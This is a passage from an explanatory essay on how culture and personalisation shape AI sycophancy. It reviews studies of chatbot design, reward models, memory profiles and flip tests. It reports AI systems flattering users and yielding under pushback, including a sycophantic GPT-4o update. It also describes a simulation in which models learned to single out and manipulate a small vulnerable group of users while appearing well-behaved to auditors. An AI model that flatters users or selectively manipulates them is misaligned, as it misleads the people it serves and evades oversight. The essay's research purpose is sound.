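If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the higher cluster would give a higher rating than a random person from the lower one only about two times in three. The researchers also identified the clusters from the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap between them. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but with ten countries the correlation of 0.52 was not statistically significant.

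The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the chatbot's design, which could include a human name, emojis, casual language and uneven response times. They also varied its sociability, which included warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. Participants talked to a chatbot with both sets of features, one set or neither.

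Across all six countries, the most humanlike chatbot got people to write more than the least humanlike one did, but it did not make them trust it more. In a game with real stakes, participants could entrust the AI with up to 100 points, and they gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount.

Humanlike chatbot design had opposite effects in Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who had a more humanlike chatbot were more inclined to use AI again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. Japanese participants whose chatbot had the humanlike design without the extra warmth showed the reverse on all three measures. This fits poorly with the common idea that Japanese religious traditions, which attribute spirits to objects, make people readier to accept humanlike machines. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who know humanlike machines well may be quicker to notice when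 one seems fake.

These country results are suggestive at best. Each version of the chatbot had about 100 participants per country, so an effect had to be about 0.4 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. A difference between two countries' effects had to be nearly 0.6. Six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons for each gave 108 estimates, and about five would be significant by chance if the design made no difference anywhere. The researchers call the country comparisons exploratory.

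If the pattern is real, it affects how people take corrections. A chatbot called Alex that corrects the meal-box company founder's figure with a casual joke and an emoji might keep her goodwill in São Paulo but lose it in Osaka. Someone comparing the two cities could easily mistake a difference in reactions to the casual style for a difference in tolerance for disagreement.

A survey also found cultural differences in what people want from AI, though it measured only stated preferences. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and they were more likely to want AI that could influence people. African Americans' answers partly resembled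 those of both groups.

People who want an AI with influence might welcome its objections, or they might also want a close relationship with it and find objections more hurtful for that reason. The respondents were imagining an ideal AI, and many people now have years of experience with real ones. The respondents' answers are therefore better treated as a historical record than as a guide to how people will rate an assistant that tells them they are wrong.

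### Drafts with manners built in

An AI's communication style also depends on the model and the language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this style differs from the user's. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss, asking for a favour, disagreeing with a decision or refusing a task. Everyone wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one in a direct, low-context style and one in an indirect, high-context style.

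The researchers counted indirect phrases, apologies and other softeners per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. The table shows how much the count changed when people used a draft.

| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

One American who disagreed with the boss without using AI wrote, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who started from the indirect draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider.

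Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft changes people's style more when it clashes with their culture. This happens mostly because people whose style is far from the draft's have further to move. The drafts almost erased both individual and cultural differences in style. On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in participants' final emails came from the draft. In the statistical model, each extra softener per 100 words in someone's unaided email reduced the later change by 0.93, so someone who started one softener higher ended up only 0.07 higher.

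The researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so the size of the shift doesn't show what an ordinary assistant would do. Their comparison of the models is a better guide. GPT-5.5 used fewer softeners than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in both English and Japanese. All three models used considerably more softeners when prompted in Japanese.

An assistant therefore has a default style, but AI systems don't all share the same one. If the founder asks about her plan in Japanese, the assistant may well give the same judgement with more apology than it would in English. That could suit her, or it could hide the problem. We can't tell which from the experiment, because its participants were expressing disagreement to a boss, not receiving it from an AI.

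### Four ways to misread a country difference

None of these studies gave people in several countries both an AI that agreed with them and one that disagreed. Anthis and colleagues showed conversations to people in four countries, but the group differences they report concern companion-like behaviour. To find out whether tolerance differs between cultures, researchers would have to test both kinds of AI within each country and compare how much ratings, choice or uptake fall when the AI disagrees, though even then they could easily get the wrong answer.

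The simplest problem is that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in four countries feel exactly the same about an AI. If 0 is neutral, their feeling is +1.5 when it agrees and +0.5 when it disagrees. They turn that feeling, f, into a rating on a seven-point scale:

rating = 4 + g + k·f

Here g is a habit of giving high ratings to everything, and k is how strongly people express a feeling on the scale.

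| Country | g | k | AI agrees | AI disagrees | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Generous | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| Emphatic | 0 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 | 1.5 |

All four countries are equally tolerant, but in a survey that asked only about the disagreeing AI, the generous country would look the most tolerant, like the generous raters described earlier. Comparing the drops corrects that mistake but makes the cautious country look twice as tolerant as the plain one.

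The gap between Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' two clusters is a difference in average ratings, so some of it could come from a habit like g. Their experiment avoids this problem by comparing different chatbots within each country. Although k can still stretch or shrink those effects, it can't reverse their direction, so it could not explain a rise in Brazil and a fall in Japan.

Researchers can estimate k by having everyone rate the same two replies, one very good and one poor. If people everywhere feel +2 about the good reply and −1 about the poor one, their ratings will be 3 points apart in the plain country, 1.5 in the cautious one and 4.5 in the emphatic one. In every country, the drop under disagreement is a third of that gap, which correctly shows that the countries are equally tolerant. The method fails if the poor reply seems worse in one country than in another, as a rude one might.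 Researchers can avoid the rating scale altogether by letting people choose which assistant to continue with.

Translation can change what researchers are testing. In back-translation, one person translates a text and another translates it back, so that researchers can compare the two versions. This catches changes in meaning better than changes in force. "You may want to look at this figure again" could come back word for word and still be a casual suggestion in one language and a serious criticism in the other. Sakai and colleagues had native speakers check that the drafts sounded natural, which helps, but a study of corrections should also ask people in each country how direct and how critical the translated message seems. Questionnaires need the same care, since the Spanish word for "disrespectful" may cover milder chatbot behavior than the English word does.

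A chatbot that writes its own replies adds a further difficulty, because the same instructions can produce different behaviour in different languages. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote their system prompts in English, but their chatbot talked to people in English and eight other languages. Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot to correct users' mistakes, and it does so in 90 per cent of English conversations but only 60 per cent of Japanese ones. If users in both groups rate it 1 point lower whenever it corrects them, the average drop will be 0.9 points among English speakers and 0.6 among Japanese speakers. Japanese speakers would appear a third less bothered by correction only because the chatbot corrected them less often.

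A better method would be to write the correction in advance, check it in each language and have the chatbot deliver it word for word. Dropping conversations in which the chatbot gave no correction would not solve the problem, because the chatbot might be most likely to omit it with users who seem easily offended.

Finally, people who take part in online studies may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours. Even a panel that matches a country's mix of ages and sexes can miss people who rarely go online. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed India in Hindi and Nigeria in English, which left out many people who mainly speak other languages. They had also planned to include China, but the model's programming interface was not available there. They excluded 481 people from the first study, most of them for failing an attention check. If such a check is harder to follow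 in one country, it will remove a different kind of person there.

A seemingly minor choice about whom to analyse can make national groups less comparable. Sakai and colleagues analysed only people who had asked for both AI drafts, 97 per cent of the Japanese but 64 per cent of the Americans. Some of the Americans who wanted neither draft said that they preferred to express what they really felt or did not trust AI with delicate matters. If a study of tolerance excluded such people from only one country, that country would look more at ease with AI than it is.

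## How personalisation learns to agree

An assistant that adapts to its user can learn from her reactions that she dislikes correction, and then correct her less. It can learn this through training on her ratings, and a stored profile of her can have a similar effect. In several experiments, models agreed with people more when given information about them, though the effect ranged from negligible to very large depending on the model. The same information can also make a correction more accurate.

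### What the system takes in and what it infers

Suppose the founder of the meal-box company has used one assistant for months and has set its style to "supportive". The assistant keeps notes about her business in its memory, can look up her past chats, and records which replies she marks with a thumbs up or down. Her messages also contain unintended cues about her, such as her name, dialect and hobbies.

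Developers can have the system write a short profile of a user and place it before the user's next question. They can also build a reward model, which predicts how highly someone will rate an answer, and use its predictions to train the assistant or choose between possible replies. A language model may also form an internal representation of the user without being instructed to.

A reasonable request for support can make an AI more likely to agree when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small Llama model on rules that emphasised one of 20 such values, or its opposite.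 Models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy; among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. The study tested rules for training, but a founder who asks for a supportive style could run into the same ambiguity.

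Models can also guess a user's background from stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their friends' jokes. Some said nothing about their background but mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to see what the model had inferred. For Google's Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4 per cent of those without stereotypes. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

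Asking the models would not have revealed this. When a user asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop. Stating one's identity helped, though not reliably. When users gave their gender and then discussed things stereotypically linked to another, the probe showed that Llama had assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

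Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which models also responded to names and dialect. Their own experiment did not test whether a model corrects people less after guessing their background. A model that did so would misjudge many users even when it guessed their background correctly, because preferences overlap so much between groups.

### How ratings can teach a system to flatter

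Suppose user u scores each answer as

score = quality + a_u × agreement

The founder asks whether her two-year figure is realistic, and a_u is how much she values agreement for its own sake. A correction has quality 4 and agreement 0, so it scores 4. A flattering answer has quality 3 and agreement 1, so it scores 3 + a_u.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from choices between two answers, applies the logistic function to the difference in scores:

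P(she prefers the flattering answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − a_u))

The flattering answer wins 73 per cent of the time if a_u is 2, 50 per cent if it is 1, and 27 per cent if it is 0. When a_u is 1, her taste for agreement exactly makes up for the lost quality.

Suppose half of all users have an a_u of 2 and the other half have an a_u of 0. The flattering answer wins half the comparisons overall, so a reward model fitted to everyone's choices gives the two answers the same score. A personalised reward model instead learns each person's preference.

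The difference grows when the system acts on these scores. One method, called best-of-n, generates several answers and shows the one with the highest predicted score. If the underlying model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers and generates eight, the chance that at least one flatters is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

With a personalised reward model, a user with an a_u of 2 therefore gets flattery 83 per cent of the time, while a user with an a_u of 0 almost never gets it. With the shared reward model, which scores the answers equally, both get it 20 per cent of the time. Personalisation gives the most flattery to the people who most want it, and in this example it also doubles the overall rate, to about 42 per cent.

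However, a shared reward model can be worse for people who want correction. If 70 per cent of users have an a_u of 2, the flattering answer wins 59 per cent of comparisons. The shared model then ranks it first for everyone, including the 30 per cent who would rather hear that the figure is wrong. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) defends personalised reward models partly on the ground that average preferences leave out people with minority views. It also warns that such models may reinforce a user's opinions through sycophancy.

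The same paper points out that the language model itself is a safeguard when the reward model only ranks its answers. In the example, this safeguard is stronger when the language model rarely flatters in the first place. If it flattered in 1 per cent of its answers instead of 20, the user who loves flattery would get it about 8 per cent of the time.

Learning from one person also means learning from little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit to it and amplify extreme preferences. A few irritable ratings in a bad week could teach the system that the founder never wants criticism. Even an accurate model of her taste doesn't guarantee good answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models rate replies that follow a user's personal criteria above replies that violate them. A high score shows that a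 reward model has learned those criteria, but not whether satisfying them makes replies less accurate.

A system can learn to treat a small group differently even without a separate reward model for each person. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that proportion, a random sample of 100 users would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users, so an auditor could miss the problem. The simulation shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it happens in real products.

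### What a rating leaves out

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a user prefers the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1. She might have an a_u of 2 and recognise that the correction is better, rating its quality 4 and that of the flattering answer 3 (3 + 2 − 4 = 1). Or she could have an a_u of 0 but believe that her figure is right, and so rate the flattering answer's quality 5 (5 + 0 − 4 = 1). Her choices would be the same whether she wanted flattery or the truth.

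*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that a system limited to observing behaviour cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one whose environment has a different scale of rewards. More ratings of the same kind would therefore not solve the problem.

Ratings also combine users' reactions to the wording of a response with their reactions to its judgement. If the founder gave low ratings because she disliked the responses' curt tone, a system that attributes those ratings to the disagreement will stop correcting her, when kinder wording might have been enough.

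The mistake can then sustain itself. Once the assistant stops correcting her, it collects no evidence about how she would take a better correction. Its agreement may also make her more confident in the two-year figure and make any later correction seem less credible. *From Observation to Intervention* describes a similar loop, in which a sycophantic model confirms the user's expectations and the user misses feedback that would have challenged them.

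### How much real ratings favour agreement

Existing reward models score agreement above correction in a substantial minority of cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

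Choosing the best of a larger number of replies made the final answer more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This matches the paper's mathematical result that optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs when such agreement is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. The problem therefore comes from which answers are rated highly, and stronger optimisation magnifies it.

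Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between answers. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In many cases people were right to prefer agreement, because the user's claim was valid.

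The preference was less benign in some parts of the data. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the preference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. It was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement, as one would expect if a_u varies between people.

Thumbs-up buttons may make this worse, because the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this produces more sycophantic reward models than independent ratings would, since a rater who shares the mistake in a question will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. The high figure in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in topics, raters and instructions.

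### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how a model behaves when it knows something about a real user in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 38 American students to use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for about two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Students sent 90 messages on average, on topics from coursework to personal finance.

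The researchers distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model agrees too readily or flatters the user to protect their positive self-image. In perspective sycophancy, it adopts the user's viewpoint, for example by explaining a political issue from the user's side, perhaps without ever saying the user is right.

The test for agreement drew ten everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. In one, the poster keeps finding a friend's hair in the food she cooks and upsets her by suggesting a hairnet. Five models answered each question with no context and with three types of context: unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, a student's own conversations, and a memory profile that a model had written from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that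 the poster had done anything wrong.

The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context, then the estimated change in percentage points with each type of context. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−1) | (+2) | +33 |
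| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | (+5) | (+3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | (−6) |

Memory profiles had by far the largest effects on Claude, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini. But the profile came with an instruction to base answers on the user's personality traits, so the instruction may have caused the effect as much as the information did. Claude barely changed when it had a student's full conversations without that instruction.

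Llama showed the opposite pattern. Jain and colleagues suggest it may have been poor at writing memory profiles. It also produced gibberish with many of the longer contexts, so its results for students' own conversations cover only 23 people.

The apparent lack of effect on GPT 5.1 is less certain than it looks in the table. Because the statistical model includes separate adjustments for men and for liberals, its headline figures strictly describe only the eight students who were neither. Averaging the model's estimates over all 38 students gives an increase of about 6 points with a memory profile. A second analysis combined all the types of context and also found a 6-point increase, which was significant before correction for multiple tests.

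The measure also has weaknesses. The researchers had ChatGPT shorten the Reddit posts, and someone reading only the short version might reasonably side with the hairnet suggestion. This casts doubt on the baseline rates more than on the changes, because each model answered the same questions with and without context. The automatic judge matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5 per cent of a sample of replies.

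Agreement did not vary significantly with the students' gender or politics. For the two models tested, it also did not vary significantly with how well the model captured their personality. The study had only 38 people, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

Perspective sycophancy varied with how accurately the model could describe a user's politics, which are hard to infer from conversations about topics such as statistics software. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested a government policy on topics such as immigration, with or without the student's conversations as context. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how similar each reply was to their own views. Including the conversations made no significant difference on its own. But when students said that a model had described their politics very accurately, they rated its replies as closer to their views than when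 the model had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT.

These shifts aren't necessarily excessive. If a user asks an AI to explain one policy on election integrity, it can honestly choose voter ID, paper ballots or many others. Choosing one she already favours involves no false statement, but if the AI does so every time, she may come to think that only her side has sensible policies.

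### Profiles, and messages that resist correction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw undeserved agreement for a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect.

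Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations increased sycophancy in three of the five models they tested. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that Jain suggested the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. In a newer study, however, unrelated technical conversations reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points. This makes length alone an unlikely explanation, although the two studies used different filler text and questions.

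Some of the 7 points could reflect reasonable trust. The researchers wrote each message for a specific fictional person, and a few of the claims were about experiences that nobody else could verify. A profile that fits such a claim might make it more believable, but it would not justify accepting a claim that is false.

Even without a profile, models are also less likely to correct a user when a single message signals little openness to disagreement. On average, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of such messages, compared with 14 per cent of those that signalled a lot of openness.

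### When users press for validation

A user can also change the assistant's answer by arguing with it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

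People pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas. For example, they criticised its first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without.

Pushback may well cause some of this difference, but the comparison can't show how much. The classification depended partly on whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that test in a conversation where nobody challenges it. People may also push back more in ambiguous disputes, where it would be harder for Claude to be fair even without pushback.

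In one case, a person wanted validation for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an overly flattering answer. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not have enough information to judge.

This kind of pressure works without memory or a reward model, but a personalised system could make its effects last. If the founder argues until the assistant accepts her two-year figure and then gives it a thumbs up, the system records a positive rating for giving way. It may also store in memory that customers stay for two years.

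### When context makes a correction better

The best argument for personalisation is that a good correction often depends on knowing the person's situation. If the founder asks whether two years is realistic, an assistant that knows nothing about her can only say that retention varies between businesses. One that remembers her trial can tell her that half her customers left within three months. The second answer is more useful and harder to dismiss.

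Anthropic describes a case in which context helped in this way. A person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said that the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Without those earlier remarks, it could only have reassured the person about the messages.

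Memory can also help an assistant avoid false corrections. If the founder has already explained that the customers who left were all on a free trial, she will rightly be annoyed if the assistant brings up the cancellations again as if they settled the matter. Knowing what she wants matters too, since a risk that is acceptable to someone with savings may be reckless for someone without them.

### Telling relevant context from mirroring

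An assistant is mirroring when it repeats the user's own beliefs as if they were an independent judgement. Researchers can test for this by changing the facts and the user's belief separately. For example, the founder might ask whether the two-year figure is realistic when the assistant's memory contains both the result of her trial and her opinion of the figure.

| Trial result in memory | Her belief in memory | Independent judgement | Mirrored judgement |
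|---|---|---|---|
| Half left within three months | Two years is realistic | Too high | Realistic |
| Half left within three months | Two years is too high | Too high | Too high |
| Almost all stayed for two years | Two years is realistic | Realistic | Realistic |
| Almost all stayed for two years | Two years is too high | Realistic | Too high |

An independent judgement changes with the trial result, while a mirrored one changes with her opinion. Both give the same answer in the second and third rows, so agreement with her alone doesn't show which kind of judgement it is.

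*PersistBench* (2026) similarly defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which stored beliefs or personal attributes influence an answer that should not depend on them. This definition excludes answers that should depend on the person. If she asks which of two sound plans would suit her better, her dislike of risk is a good reason to recommend the safer one, but it does not justify raising the estimate of how long customers will stay.

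*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can ignore, constrain, update or use a memory as appropriate. An assistant answering the founder's question might ignore her politics and use the trial result. It might also treat her years in catering as evidence about food but not about subscriptions, and replace an old retention figure once she has better data.

The distinction is harder to apply when an assistant stores a belief as a fact. Her trial data come from a record, but "my co-founder never listens" is one person's account of a dispute. An assistant that stores it that way could side with her in every later argument and appear to be using relevant context. *OP-Bench* (2026) treats consistently taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas as a separate kind of sycophancy, alongside accepting factual errors and confirming memories that do not exist.

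Summarising conversations may create more of these false facts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on conversations in which simulated users expressed misconceptions. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, and extracting memories from the conversations made the problem substantially worse, possibly because a summary drops the doubts and objections around a claim. If the founder once asked whether customers might stay for two years, and the assistant explained why they probably would not, the note "expects customers to stay two years" would record her mistake without the correction.

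## Adapting the delivery while keeping the judgement fixed

An assistant can know a lot about a user without agreeing with her more. The main proposal is that the assistant should adapt the delivery of a correction to the user, but not its judgement, unless she supplies facts that bear on the question. If the founder of the meal-box company says she is anxious, the assistant can word the problem more gently. But if she says the customers who cancelled were all on a free trial, it should reconsider whether her two-year figure is wrong.

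A relevant fact would change the answer no matter who reported it. The free trial would matter just as much if her accountant had mentioned it, but nobody's anxiety affects how long subscribers stay.

### Counting flipped judgements

A developer can use a flip test to check whether an assistant follows this rule. They attach many user profiles to a question with a known answer and ask the assistant each version several times. A grader who can't see the profiles then records only the verdict in each reply, such as "too high" or "realistic". If the facts are the same but the verdicts differ, the judgement has flipped.

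Some flips happen by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the assistant tells an expert founder that her figure is too high with probability p, and a distressed founder with probability q. The chance that an answer to one contradicts an answer to the other is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two answers to the same founder can also contradict each other. Averaged over the two founders, the chance of that is

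p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The difference between these two rates is (p − q)². If p is 0.95 and q is 0.65, verdicts flip in 36.5 per cent of pairs with different founders and 27.5 per cent of pairs with the same founder. The gap is only 9 points, even though the distressed founder misses the correction 35 per cent of the time and the expert 5 per cent. A flip test should therefore report how often each profile gets the correction, as well as the number of flips.

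*ConsistencyAI* (2025) similarly compared answers given to different personas with repeated answers to the same persona. For most models, answers differed more in meaning between personas than between repeats. Many models still named the same people, places and organisations, so the personas mostly changed the emphasis.

A change of emphasis can make readers miss a correction even when the assistant's judgement stays the same. Testers therefore need to ask readers, ideally people who resemble each profile, to say in their own words what the assistant thinks of the plan. If the assistant keeps its judgement in 98 per cent of indirect replies but only 60 per cent of readers can restate it, about 59 per cent of users receive the correction, compared with 81 per cent if both figures are 90 per cent.

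A stubborn assistant would pass this test easily, so some versions of the question should include a new fact that ought to change the verdict. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making models less sycophantic can make them worse at revising their answers for good reasons.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests both sides of the rule. Half of its 1,000 questions require the user's history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The overall score averages the two halves, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. An assistant that gets 95 per cent of the personal questions and 65 per cent of the factual ones right scores 80, the same as one that gets 80 per cent of each.

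### One figure, four founders

Suppose four founders submit the same plan with the same trial data. The assistant judges that the plan's two-year figure is too high, that half the trial customers left within three months, and that at that rate the cash would run out within a year.

| Founder | Reply |
|---|---|
| Expert | "A two-year lifetime is too high. Half the trial cohort left within three months, and at that rate you run out of cash within a year. Is there any reason to think the cohort was unusual?" |
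| Novice | "Two years is too high. Half the people in your trial cancelled within three months. If new customers do the same, you will have less coming in than the plan assumes, and the money will run out within a year. Start by replacing the two years in your revenue sheet with a figure based on the trial." |
| Prefers indirectness | "The trial gives the forecast something solid to build on. Half the customers left within three months, so the forecast needs a much shorter lifetime than two years. At the trial's rate, the cash would run out within a year." |
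| In distress | "I'm sorry this week has been so hard. One thing can't wait until after you sign the lease. Two years is too high, because half your trial customers left within three months, and at that rate the cash would run out within a year. The smaller points can wait until you've slept." |

The assistant asks the expert a question because she may have information the assistant lacks. It gives the novice an explanation and a next step, since she might stop listening if told only that she is wrong.

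The third founder has asked for indirect wording, so the assistant is not guessing her preference from her name or nationality. The assistant never writes "you are wrong", but a reader would be unlikely to believe the two-year figure after reading its reply.

The fourth reply leaves out the smaller problems but includes the one that affects the lease. If the founder seemed to be in danger, the assistant should deal with that first and return to the plan another day, which is very different from telling her the plan is fine.

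### Settings, advance agreements and minimum corrections

Users could choose the delivery themselves. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave 327 office and technical workers sliders for a chatbot's formality, empathy, sociability, humour and personification (how much it seems like a person). Average preferences mostly fell near the middle, but people wanted more formality for coding and customer service, and more empathy for wellbeing. A single setting for every task would suit many people badly.

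None of those sliders controlled disagreement, so the main proposal would allow them. A slider marked "supportive" is riskier because a model may respond to it by agreeing more with the user. "Gentler wording, same verdict" would be a clearer label.

Before reading the founder's plan, the assistant could also ask how she wants to be challenged, such as whether she prefers to hear serious problems before or after the strengths, and whether she prefers direct statements or questions. She would answer before knowing what the criticism was, so she couldn't use her answers to avoid a particular criticism.

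Another design sets a minimum amount of correction that rises with the stakes. An assistant following it would mention a possible error if

p × u × L > c

where p is the probability that the error is real, u is the chance that mentioning it leads the user to fix it, L is the loss if she doesn't, and c is the cost of mentioning it in time and annoyance.

Suppose u is 0.5 and c is equivalent to $10. If the retention error could cost $40,000, the error is worth mentioning when p is above 0.05 per cent, while a clumsy heading that could cost $40 is worth mentioning only when p is above 50 per cent. If the founder hates interruptions, so that c is $30, the threshold for the retention error rises only to 0.15 per cent, but the heading is never worth mentioning. Her dislike of interruptions can therefore determine whether she hears about the heading, but it hardly affects whether she hears about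 the retention error.

Taken literally, this rule would bury her in warnings about things that have a 1-in-2,000 chance of mattering. Each false alarm would also make her less likely to act on the next warning, which lowers u. A practical version would limit the number of warnings and start with those where the expected loss is largest.

Developers could also train assistants on outcomes instead of ratings, since assistants trained on ratings can learn to agree with users. They could measure whether an answer was accurate, whether the user learned something, and whether she later regretted her decision. But if the founder abandons the plan after being corrected, nobody will find out how long her customers would have stayed. She might also regret a sound decision that turned out badly.

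It is easier to learn delivery from outcomes. A developer could keep the judgement fixed, vary the wording at random, and see which version leads most founders to correct the error. The developer should also include some mistaken corrections and count how many founders reject them, or the assistant will just learn to be persuasive.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has contained a rule close to the main proposal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that a model could infer the tone a user wanted from hints in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity were also defaults, but only an explicit instruction could override them. OpenAI also promised never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

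This rule gives users more power than the main proposal does. The founder's preference for a supportive tone should not change the verdict on her figure, but an explicit instruction to accept the figure might. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. It does within one conversation, but less so if she saves the instruction and has forgotten it six months later.

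OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice of a larger revision on 29 October, which reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also added guidance on memory and personalisation, changed some defaults and removed most of the detailed guidance on style, so the distinction OpenAI drew in March may no longer apply in the same form.

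On the same day, OpenAI announced a less flattering version of GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans, but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. How much flattery a person got could therefore depend on their subscription as well as their preferences.

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT also let users choose a personality style such as "Professional", "Friendly" or "Candid" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It lets Claude choose a compassionate framing that doesn't mislead, and lets users ask for blunt feedback.

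Models can fall short of the goals these documents describe. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company now publishes tests for compliance with the Model Spec and reports that newer models do better, partly because it judges older models by more recent rules.

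### Can a model change its tone and nothing else?

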